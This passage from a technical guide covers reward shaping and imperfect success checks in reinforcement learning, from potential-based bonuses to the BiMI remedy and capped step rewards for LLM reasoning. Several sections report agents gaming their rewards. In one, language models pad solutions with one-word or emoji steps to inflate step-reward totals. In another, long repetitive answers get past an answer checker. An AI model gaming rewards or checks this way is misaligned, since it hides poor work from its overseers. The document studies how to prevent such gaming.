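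Φ = −t × (5 − n − 0.5) / 5

where t is an estimate of the number of steps to the goal. Each step costs 1, so this is an estimate of the cost still to come. The 0.5 assumes that the agent is halfway to its next target. A designer with landmark checks could use the same formula by counting landmarks instead of flags.

### Looking less far ahead

A shaped agent still has to learn from rewards that may be many steps away. *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng and colleagues, 2021) uses the estimate to shorten that distance. If h(s) is a heuristic, meaning a rough estimate of the reward still available from state s, the agent trains with

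reward: r + (1 − λ)γh(s′)
discount factor: λγ

where λ is between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, this is the original problem. At λ = 0, the agent simply moves to whichever next state offers the best combination of immediate reward and estimated future reward. Between these extremes, the heuristic stands in for part of the distant future, and the agent learns the near future from experience. In tests on a simulated hopping robot, Cheng and colleagues attributed the faster learning to this shorter horizon combined with the heuristic's guidance.

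The price is that the best policy can change when λ is below 1. Suppose γ is 1 and λ is 0.2, and the agent chooses between two screens. On the right screen, one more step completes the task and earns 1, but the heuristic gives it only 0.5. The wrong screen leads nowhere, but its labels match the instruction and the heuristic gives it 0.9. The totals are

right screen: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6
wrong screen: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.72

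so the wrong screen wins, and more experience won't change that. If the heuristic gave the wrong screen its real value of zero, the right screen would win even with an estimate of zero, by 0.2 to 0.

This is why pessimistic heuristics, whose estimates never exceed the reward the best policy could get, suit the method better. If a heuristic overestimates a state's value, it can draw the agent there from every state that leads to it, and the agent never receives the predicted reward. An underestimate matters only if the agent gives up a good state for another one, and a pessimistic heuristic guarantees that the other state is worth at least its estimate.

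The advice to start with high estimates applies when experience can correct them. In ordinary Q-learning, an overestimate is only a starting value, so the agent explores the state and the estimate falls. With a shortened horizon, the overestimate is part of the reward and stays there until the designer raises λ, so a low estimate is safer. For a check with many false positives, a pessimistic version might raise the estimate only when two different checks agree.

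### An early test on written instructions

*Mapping Instructions and Visual Observations to Actions with Reinforcement Learning* (Misra, Langford and Artzi, 2017) combined a true reward with potential-based bonuses. The agent saw a picture of a board with up to 20 blocks and had to carry out instructions such as "Place the Toyota east of SRI". It chose among 81 actions at each step, and the tasks took 15.4 steps on average.

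The training software had the correct position of every block, so it could check success directly. The agent earned 1 for stopping when the blocks were in the right places and −1 for stopping anywhere else. Blocked moves also earned −1, and every other move earned a small penalty. An agent acting at random would almost never earn the positive reward, so Misra and colleagues added two bonuses. The first rewarded reducing the distance to the goal. The second used demonstrations, giving a high potential to actions that matched the demonstrator's in a similar situation.

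They measured how far the blocks were from their correct positions at the end, in block widths. These are averages over the development tasks, using the best of three training runs:

| Training | Distance from goal |
|---|---|
| None, the agent stops at once | 5.95 |
| Imitating demonstrations only | 4.65 |
| True reward and both bonuses | 3.60 |
| The same without the distance bonus | 4.33 |
| The same without the demonstration bonus | 3.74 |
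| True reward and distance bonus, with no demonstrations at all | 5.45 |
| Distance from the goal as the whole reward | 8.36 |

Removing the demonstration bonus did little harm because the agent had already learned from the demonstrations by imitation before reinforcement learning began. Without the bonus or the imitation learning, it did only slightly better than an agent that stopped immediately. Demonstrations for just 12.5% of the training tasks gave most of the benefit.

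In the last row, the distance to the goal replaced the true reward. Training failed to converge, and the agent left the blocks further from the goal than if it had done nothing. The agent also lost its completion reward, so this isn't a clean test of the potential formula.

The theorem doesn't cover the agent that did best. The theorem concerns the total reward over an attempt, but Misra and colleagues trained this agent to maximise the reward for each action separately, which they expected to need less data. An agent trained this way ignores later rewards that would offset a penalty now, so the distance bonus discourages it from moving a block around an obstacle. They added the demonstrations for this reason. When they used both bonuses but trained on the total reward, the average distance was 5.57. They blame the small amount of training data, but the bonuses for intermediate moves also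 cancel out of that total.

The agent also had trouble finishing. It used all 40 permitted steps in 55.2% of development attempts. On average, it came within 2.72 block widths of the goal but ended 3.60 block widths away.

### Potentials that change or remember

A designer may want to revise the potential during training, for example after an audit finds false passes. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that this is safe if the bonus is

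F = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s)

where Φₖ is the version of the potential in use at step k. The number that the agent receives on entering a state must be the same number that it repays on leaving. Suppose it receives 0.5 on entering a screen, and the designer then raises the screen's potential to 0.8. If the agent has to repay 0.8 on leaving, it loses 0.3 and the sum no longer cancels.

When the software stores past steps and learns from them again later, it is easy to update only one of the two potentials in a stored step. According to Bahrpeyma, this breaks the guarantee that the bonus leaves the goal unchanged. Updating both to the current version gives a valid bonus, but the learner's target then changes every time the potential is revised.

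A potential can also depend on things other than the current screen, such as which sentences have passed so far. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that a potential based on the history of visited states keeps the guarantee. If the potential depends on the action, the amount subtracted from an action's value differs between actions. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains that the agent must then add the potential back before comparing actions.

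| What the potential depends on | Does the guarantee hold? |
|---|---|
| A schedule fixed in advance | Yes, if the time counts as part of the state |
| A record of the attempt so far | Yes, if the record counts as part of the state |
| The action | Only if the agent corrects for the potential when choosing |
| The agent's own estimates or policy | Not for the original task without a further proof |
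| Information from after the step | No |

The fourth row matters most for recent methods. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gets its potentials from a model that interprets images, and improves them throughout training. It relies on the 2012 theorem to claim that this introduces no bias, however wrong the potentials are. On Bahrpeyma's narrower reading, if the revisions depend on what the agent has learned, the theorem's guarantee applies to a larger process that includes the agent's learning, and may not preserve the best policy for the original task. A designer can avoid the dispute by keeping the potential fixed for long periods and revising it only between those periods.

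Other recent work tries to make arbitrary bonuses safe. Generalized Reward Matching (2024), a method Bahrpeyma describes, lets the designer add any bonus as long as all of it is subtracted by the end of the attempt, and no part is subtracted before the agent receives it. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) instead adjusts the bonus whenever the agent's own estimates indicate that it would make a worse action look better, and doesn't require the full bonus to be subtracted. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game with very rare rewards, this preserved the benefit of a bonus for exploring new places, while earlier methods based on subtracting the bonus did no better than training without one. But the adjustment needs good estimates of the true reward, which are hard to get when true success is rarely observed.

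*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the choice of potential affects the speed of learning but not the best policy. According to Bahrpeyma, Müller and Kudenko found in 2025 that even adding the same constant to every potential, which shouldn't matter in theory, measurably changed how well shaping worked with neural networks. Wiewiora's result suggests this happens because adding the constant is equivalent to raising or lowering all the starting estimates.

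### Why the bonus disappears in group-relative training

Many language-model agents learn through group-relative training, which usually gives each attempt a single total score. In this setup, a potential-based bonus has no effect if γ is 1 and the final potential is zero. All attempts in a group start from the same state, so the bonus changes every total by −Φ(s₀), and subtracting the group's average removes that constant.

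For example, four attempts at the four-sentence article might earn true rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, and accumulate bonuses of 0.75, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 before the end. Subtracting those bonuses at the end leaves totals of 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the advantages are the same as without the bonus. If all four attempts fail, the group still gives no learning signal, however far each attempt got.

Scoring each action by the rewards that follow it doesn't solve this. From a state with potential Φ(s), the remaining bonuses add up to −Φ(s) whichever action the agent takes. If Φ(s) is 0.5, a later success scores 0.5 and a later failure scores −0.5. Subtracting Φ(s) can make the updates less erratic when it is a good estimate of the chance of success, but it doesn't change their average direction. An agent that never succeeds still has no reason to prefer one action over another.

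The bonus can guide an agent only if the training method responds to it before the repayment arrives. Q-learning does this because it bases an action's value partly on its estimate for the next state. Methods that train a separate model to estimate future reward can do the same, but that model takes extra computing power, which group-relative training was designed to avoid.

A designer could instead omit the repayment. The group of four would then score 1.75, 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and a group of failures would also give a learning signal. But the attempt with four false passes would score above the group's average of 0.875, so training would reinforce it. The designer would therefore need another way to limit the reward from false passes, such as rewarding each sentence only once.

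## Limiting what a false positive can earn

Suppose an agent earns 1 for reaching the goal, and a check wrongly gives it 0.1 for every step it spends in the wrong room. Over 100 steps it can earn 10 in that room, so a well-trained agent will stay there. If the check rewards the agent only once, it can earn only 0.1 in the room, and the goal is the better choice.

One-time bonuses can still add up, and ten such rooms would be worth as much as the goal. If a check can give at most n bonuses of size b, a failed attempt earns at most n × b, which the designer can keep below the reward for success. In the four-sentence article, a bonus of 0.2 per sentence limits a failed attempt to 0.8, while a success always earns at least 1. Discounting weakens this guarantee. With a discount factor of 0.95, a goal 50 steps away is worth only 0.08 now, so an agent that must choose between the goal and an immediate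 false bonus of 0.1 gets more discounted reward from the bonus.

Group-relative training further weakens the protection that small bonuses give. In the earlier group of four attempts, a bonus of 0.25 put the attempt with four false passes above the group's average. With a bonus of 0.1, the scores are 1.3, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and that attempt falls below the average of 0.5. But if the whole group fails, only the bonuses differ, and dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels their size. The attempt with the most false passes then gets the same large advantage whether each bonus is 0.25 or 0.001. A designer who relies on small bonuses should divide by a fixed number instead.

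### Rewards from similarity to an instruction

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, studied a check that can reward the agent at every step. A vision-language model, which processes both pictures and text, turns the agent's behaviour and the instruction into two vectors (lists of numbers). The reward is their cosine similarity, which is highest when the vectors point in the same direction.

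Of the two versions tested, Pixl2R compares the instruction with the latest picture, and ELLM- compares it with changes over several recent pictures. In both, the agent works through a list of instructions, moving to the next once its total reward for the current one reaches 2.0. That limit is high, since the final goal is worth only 1. An unrelated action that scores 0.3 at every step would reach the limit in seven steps.

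To find out what the similarity score responds to, Huang and colleagues took matching pairs of behaviour and instruction and altered one side:

| Change | What a good check should notice |
|---|---|
| Play the pictures in reverse | The agent undid the task |
| Add "do not" to the instruction | The agent did what it was told to avoid |
| Join two tasks and swap their order on one side | The agent did them in the wrong order |
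| Join two tasks and cut one from one side | The behaviour and the instructions no longer cover the same tasks |

The altered pairs still scored high, even though the researchers had used similar pairs as negative examples when adapting the models to the games. The score seems to depend heavily on shared words and objects. "Take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" differ by one word but lead to very different states.

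A different score may handle such cases better. In *FoMo rewards*, Lubana, Brehmer and colleagues (2023) fed an encoded version of the agent's behaviour to a language model and used the probability the model assigned to the instruction as the reward. Correct behaviour scored higher than reversed behaviour, a single repeated picture or behaviour from another task. But they didn't train any agents with this reward, so we can't tell from this test whether an agent could learn to exploit it.

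### Worse than having no instructions

Huang and colleagues trained agents in three environments where the true reward is rare. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, they wrote 97 instructions for getting through the game. In Minigrid, the agent had to touch several objects in the right order across nine rooms. In Crafter, a survival game, they gave the agent a fixed list of instructions leading to a diamond.

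All agents used PPO, a standard policy-gradient method. One comparison agent received no extra reward, and another used DEIR, which rewards new observations regardless of the instructions. The scores combine success rates on the subtasks and are comparable only within a column.

| Extra reward | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Exploration only (DEIR) | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
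| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |

Both similarity rewards did worse than exploration in every environment, and no better than having no extra reward. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents received rewards over large areas of the screen, including for falling off cliffs. In Minigrid, the models also missed many real successes, probably because Minigrid's simple shapes look unlike their training images.

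An ordinary accuracy test did little to reveal this problem. On held-out Crafter examples, 98% of the single-picture model's acceptances were correct, but those examples came from a prepared dataset rather than from a learning agent's own behaviour.

Crafter also had a problem that a better check wouldn't solve. The fixed instructions didn't tell the agent what to do when a zombie attacked, so following them could make it harder to survive.

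### False positives and false negatives compared

To separate the effects of false negatives and false positives, Huang and colleagues replaced the model with a program that could read the game's internal state. One version left out the reward for some subgoals. Another rewarded every subgoal but also gave a reward of 0.1 at wrong locations covering a chosen share of the map. The false positives lowered the final score more than the missing rewards did, even though each wrong location gave its reward only once.

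The comparison isn't quite even, because removing 10% of the subgoals affects only a few rewards, while covering 10% of the map can create false rewards in a great many places. Still, it shows that small false rewards can do harm when there are enough of them.

A second experiment used three rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* and RND, an exploration bonus that also rewards unfamiliar observations. The middle column gives the area under the total reward curve during training, so a higher figure means faster learning.

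| Extra reward | Learning score | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | All failed | 0% |
| Exploration | 0.550 | 100% |
| Exact instruction reward | 0.287 | 100% |
| Exploration and exact instruction reward | 0.608 | 100% |
| Exploration, with small false rewards near each target | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Exploration, with instruction rewards available in any order | 0.051 | 16.7% |

Huang and colleagues treat the exploration-only agent as the extreme case of false negatives because it gets no instruction rewards. It still did much better than the two agents with false positives. It even learned faster than the agent with only exact instruction rewards, because it discovered that it could jump straight to a rope instead of taking the longer route in the instructions.

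When the agent could collect the rewards in any order, it kept heading for the exit, the target of the last instruction, without first getting the key. Completing every subtask would have earned the highest total, but the false reward was much easier to find, and most runs never progressed beyond it.

The result depends on the agent having another source of guidance, here the exploration bonus. Without it, an agent whose check missed every success would be in the same situation as the agents in the first row, where every run failed.

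### The argument from overestimated states

Huang and colleagues explain the difference with the theory of heuristic-guided reinforcement learning, in which an estimate h(s) replaces part of the future reward. V*(s) is the discounted reward that the best policy would earn from state s. If reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, V*(s) is the discount factor raised to the number of steps remaining.

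Suppose the check wrongly marks "get the key" as done, so the agent seems to be 10 steps from the goal. With a discount factor of 0.95, the state's estimated value is 0.95¹⁰, or 0.60. But the agent has to go back for the key, which puts it 30 steps from the goal, so the true value is 0.95³⁰, or 0.21. This false positive makes the state look almost three times as valuable as it is, while a false negative would make a good state look worthless.

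The theory limits how much performance the agent loses by training with the estimate, apart from any loss because training hasn't found the best policy for the altered reward:

loss ≤ (1 − λ)γ × (U + O)

As before, γ is the discount factor and λ sets how much the agent relies on its own experience. U adds up the underestimates, V*(s) − h(s), along the best policy's path. O adds up the amounts by which h(s) exceeds the best value available under the altered reward, along the path the agent takes. Both sums discount later steps.

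If the estimate is pessimistic, O is zero or negative, and U alone limits the loss. Pessimism requires that in every state s, the best action's reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state is at least h(s). One overestimated state can break this condition, and O can then grow because the agent favors overestimated states and visits them more often.

The argument assumes that completing an instruction means reaching a definite set of states, which doesn't suit an instruction such as "wait until the spider goes away" very well. The proof uses an estimate built from V*, which is unknown during training, whereas the agents in the experiments received the similarity score itself. A larger upper limit also doesn't prove a larger loss. Underestimates still increase U, so the theory doesn't justify a check that rejects everything.

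### A threshold, a single payment and a deduction

The remedy that Huang and colleagues propose is called BiMI, short for binary mutual information. It changes the similarity reward in three ways.

The first is a calibrated threshold. The designer collects behaviour known to match its instructions and sets the threshold so that at least 90% of these examples pass. The paper's pseudocode seems to contain a mistake, because it uses the 90th percentile of the scores, which only about 10% of the matching examples would exceed. The 10th percentile gives the intended result and is consistent with the paper's reported acceptance rates of 95% to 98% for matches.

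This calibration controls the true positive rate but not the false positive rate. In Minigrid, the single-picture model accepted 96% of the matching test pairs, but only 70% of its acceptances were correct. A designer who wants to limit false positives also needs labelled failures, preferably from the agent being trained.

The second change is to reward the agent only once for each instruction, when the score first passes the threshold, and then move to the next instruction. A false positive can no longer earn reward at every step, but it uses up the instruction's only reward, so the agent gains nothing extra by going back and carrying out the instruction properly.

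The third is a deduction for signals that pass too often. If p is the share of steps in the previous round of training at which an instruction's score was above the threshold, the reward is

1 − p if the score passes now, and 0 otherwise.

If "climb the ladder" passes at 40% of all steps, including many where the agent is nowhere near a ladder, its reward falls to 0.6, while an instruction that passes at 1% of steps earns 0.99. The deduction needs no labels, but it lowers the reward for instructions that the agent really does have to repeat as well as for false signals.

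Each cell below gives the result for Pixl2R and then for ELLM-:

| Reward | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original similarity | 0.142, 0.150 | 12.4, 19.4 | 9.4, 10.8 |
| Threshold and single payment | 0.137, 0.151 | 31.2, 29.7 | 10.7, 11.1 |
| Full BiMI | 0.162, 0.156 | 37.5, 33.6 | 8.0, 9.4 |
| Original similarity and exploration | 0.176, 0.178 | 17.3, 30.9 | 10.4, 11.8 |
| Full BiMI and exploration | 0.267, 0.279 | 57.7, 56.2 | 11.0, 13.1 |

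The threshold and one-time reward account for most of the gain in Minigrid. They produced almost no gain in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where less frequent rewards also left the agent with less guidance. BiMI worked best there when combined with exploration, which helped the agent get from one reward to the next.

In Crafter, both agents did worse with the deduction than with the original similarity reward. Survival depends on repeating actions such as drinking water, and the deduction lowered the reward for these actions as if their frequency were a sign of error. A designer should leave out the deduction when a task requires repetition, or compare how often the signal passes with how often the action is needed.

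The gains look smaller compared with exploration alone, which scored 0.174, 55.5 and 19.7. Adding BiMI to exploration raised the Montezuma score by more than half, made little difference in Minigrid and lowered the Crafter score by at least a third. In Crafter, every agent that used the instructions did worse than plain PPO.

### How strict the threshold should be

Most checks that produce a score let the designer trade false positives against false negatives. Suppose an agent succeeds in 5% of its attempts and trains in groups of eight. The last column shows the average difference in advantage between a success and a failure, calculated with the formula from Rad and colleagues for groups of this size.

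| Setting | TPR | FPR | J | Deserved rewards | Groups with no reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 11% | 1% | 1.03 |
| Strict | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 57% | 70% | 1.20 |
| Very strict | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 72% | 97% | 0.13 |

The loose setting has the highest J, but the agent learns slightly faster with the strict one because a rare reward stands out more. With groups of four, the agent learns faster with the loose setting (0.89 against 0.82), because most groups scored by the strict check contain no reward. The loose setting is also faster at 50% success in groups of eight (1.07 against 0.97). So if the errors are random, the choice between these two settings matters less than the share of deserved rewards suggests, and the designer can loosen the threshold as the agent improves.

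The very strict setting has the highest share of deserved rewards, but it gives the agent too little to learn from. It rewards only about 2.5 successes per 1,000 attempts, and its gap is about a ninth of the strict setting's. A designer should stop raising the threshold when nearly every group gets no reward, or when accepted successes come from only a few easy tasks.

Systematic errors strengthen the case for a stricter check only if the higher threshold rejects the agent's tricks. Suppose a trick always passes at both the loose and strict settings. Correct work earns 0.95 on average with the loose check and 0.5 with the strict one, so the stricter check makes the trick more attractive relative to correct work. Before raising a threshold, the designer should check how known tricks score, as well as ordinary failures.

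Strictness is also safer when rejected attempts are easy to replace and training ignores them. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) improved a robot's policy partly with imagined attempts. A video-generating model predicted the results of the robot's actions, and a vision-language model judged whether each predicted attempt succeeded. They then trained the policy to imitate the accepted attempts and ignored the rest.

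When asked for a direct yes or no, the judge was too generous. On 40 attempts labelled by people, its verdicts were:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| True successes (22) | 15 | 7 |
| True failures (18) | 8 | 10 |

That gives a TPR of 68%, an FPR of 44% and a J of only 0.24. Guo and colleagues therefore accepted an attempt only when the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. They report that this substantially reduced false positives. But 18 failures are too few to establish a low error rate. Even if the stricter judge had accepted none of them, its FPR could still be as high as 15%.

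Average success on five tasks, including stacking blocks and scooping food, rose from 46.0% to 86.8% over two rounds. Imitating only the successful real attempts instead raised it to 75.2%. The ablations varied the amount of imagined data and the use of real attempts but not the threshold, so they don't show how much the threshold contributed.

The model that generated the videos could also produce false successes. When trained only on expert demonstrations, it showed success in 11 of 20 physical interactions that had really failed. Training it on the robot's own attempts as well, including failures, reduced this to 1 in 20. A strict judge can't catch these errors if the video looks convincing.

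### When missed successes do the damage

In adversarial imitation, false negatives become more common as the agent improves. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell expert demonstrations from the agent's attempts, and the agent earns a reward for looking like the expert. This works at first because the agent nearly always fails. Once it starts to succeed, its successes are still labeled "not expert", so the discriminator learns to reject them based on features unrelated to the task.

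Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020), in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, measured the damage from false negatives in a grid world where an agent follows simple written instructions. To diagnose the problem, they used the environment's true reward to remove successful attempts from the discriminator's negative examples. The agent never received this reward.

They also developed a remedy that needs no true reward. It pairs each of the agent's attempts with a different, randomly chosen instruction, so a trip to the yellow key might be paired with "go to the red ball". The attempt almost certainly fails the new instruction, so it is a safe negative example. A second discriminator learns to tell finished demonstrations from unfinished ones, which discourages the agent from stopping early.

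The table shows success rates with 1/64 of the demonstrations needed for direct imitation to solve each task:

| Training | Go to an object | Pick up an object | Put one object next to another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial imitation | 52.3% | 60.4% | 26.9% |
| True successes removed from the negatives | 99.5% | 98.2% | 66.7% |
| Mismatched instructions and finish detector | 98.9% | 96.5% | 98.2% |

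These results are compatible with the experiments by Huang and colleagues, where missing rewards left the rest of the signal intact and exploration could make up for them. Here, the discriminator misjudges the behaviour that training is meant to produce. As the agent approaches the expert's level, the discriminator can end up rewarding the agent's successes as little as its failures, so J approaches zero.

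Removing false negatives can also create false positives. When Żołna and colleagues built the mismatched examples from expert demonstrations alone and left out the finish detector, success on the hardest task was 53.1% with the full set of demonstrations, compared with 94.9% for ordinary adversarial imitation. The discriminator's training data included none of the agent's own mistakes, and the agent seems to have exploited this. Adding the finish detector raised success to 99.6%.

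### Capping and combining rewards for steps

Language models that solve problems in several steps can earn a reward for each step, usually from another model trained to judge whether steps are correct. Adding up these rewards lets the agent earn more just by writing more steps.

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) added step rewards to a reward for the correct final answer. Their model began to pad its solutions with steps containing a single word or an emoji. The judge gave some of these steps only 0.12 to 0.20 each, but one response had so many that its total reached 146.42. The model ended up less accurate than one trained with the final-answer reward alone.

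They propose two limits. The first, Clip, gives a step with score r a reward of

r − η if r is below a threshold η, and 0 otherwise.

The second, Delta, gives each step a reward equal to its own score minus the next step's score, treating the last step's score as zero. Suppose a solution has three useful steps scoring 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96, followed by three empty ones scoring 0.20, 0.12 and 0.13. These scores sum to 3.36. With η at 0.9, Clip gives the useful steps zero and the empty ones −0.70, −0.78 and −0.77, for a total of −2.25. Under Delta, the intermediate scores cancel, so the total is the first step's score, 0.98, however many steps the agent adds.

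Delta resembles a potential-based bonus with the sign reversed, and this changes which step gets the credit. From any step before the last, the remaining rewards add up to that step's score. The agent can still learn that one step was better than another, but it can't increase its total reward by repeating steps. Gao and colleagues report that both limits made training more stable.

Capping the total doesn't make a bad step count against the good ones. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, instead judge a solution by its lowest-scoring step. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst one's score, and later steps get zero. For three steps scoring 0.9, −0.6 and 0.8, the two rules give:

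| | Step 1 | Step 2 (wrong) | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of this score and later ones | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Minimum rule | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |

Summing step scores can give a wrong step a positive value because a good score follows it. In one real example, summing would have encouraged the opening steps, which only described a plan, and discouraged the flawed solution after them. A model trained this way learns to plan without solving anything. Using the minimum score instead discourages the solution up to its first serious error, and extra steps can't raise the score. The version used in practice is smoother and puts most of the weight on the lowest scores.

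They report that training with summed rewards collapsed almost immediately. With the minimum rule, models performed as well as those trained on final-answer rewards, in about 30% as many steps. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did best, averaging 53.3% on five mathematics tests, when the step rewards were supplemented with 10% final-answer rewards.

Like requiring every sentence in a help article to match, the minimum rule lets a single false rejection spoil a correct solution. It also doesn't stop an agent from avoiding judgement by writing fewer steps. Cheng and colleagues saw models learn to produce solutions with one step or none.

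Step rewards may not be worth the effort for every task. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports trying several ways of dividing solutions into steps and scoring them, including model judges and rules that compared intermediate values. None gave a useful learning signal on either of two datasets at any of three model sizes. Signals that looked plausible were specific to one kind of problem, so a scheme for linear algebra didn't suit logical inference.

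The final reward still needs its own audit. Cheng and colleagues also found that the answer checker had marked some long, repetitive responses correct, and these responses caused training to collapse within five updates. Limits on the step rewards did not prevent this, because the false positives came from the check on the final answer.
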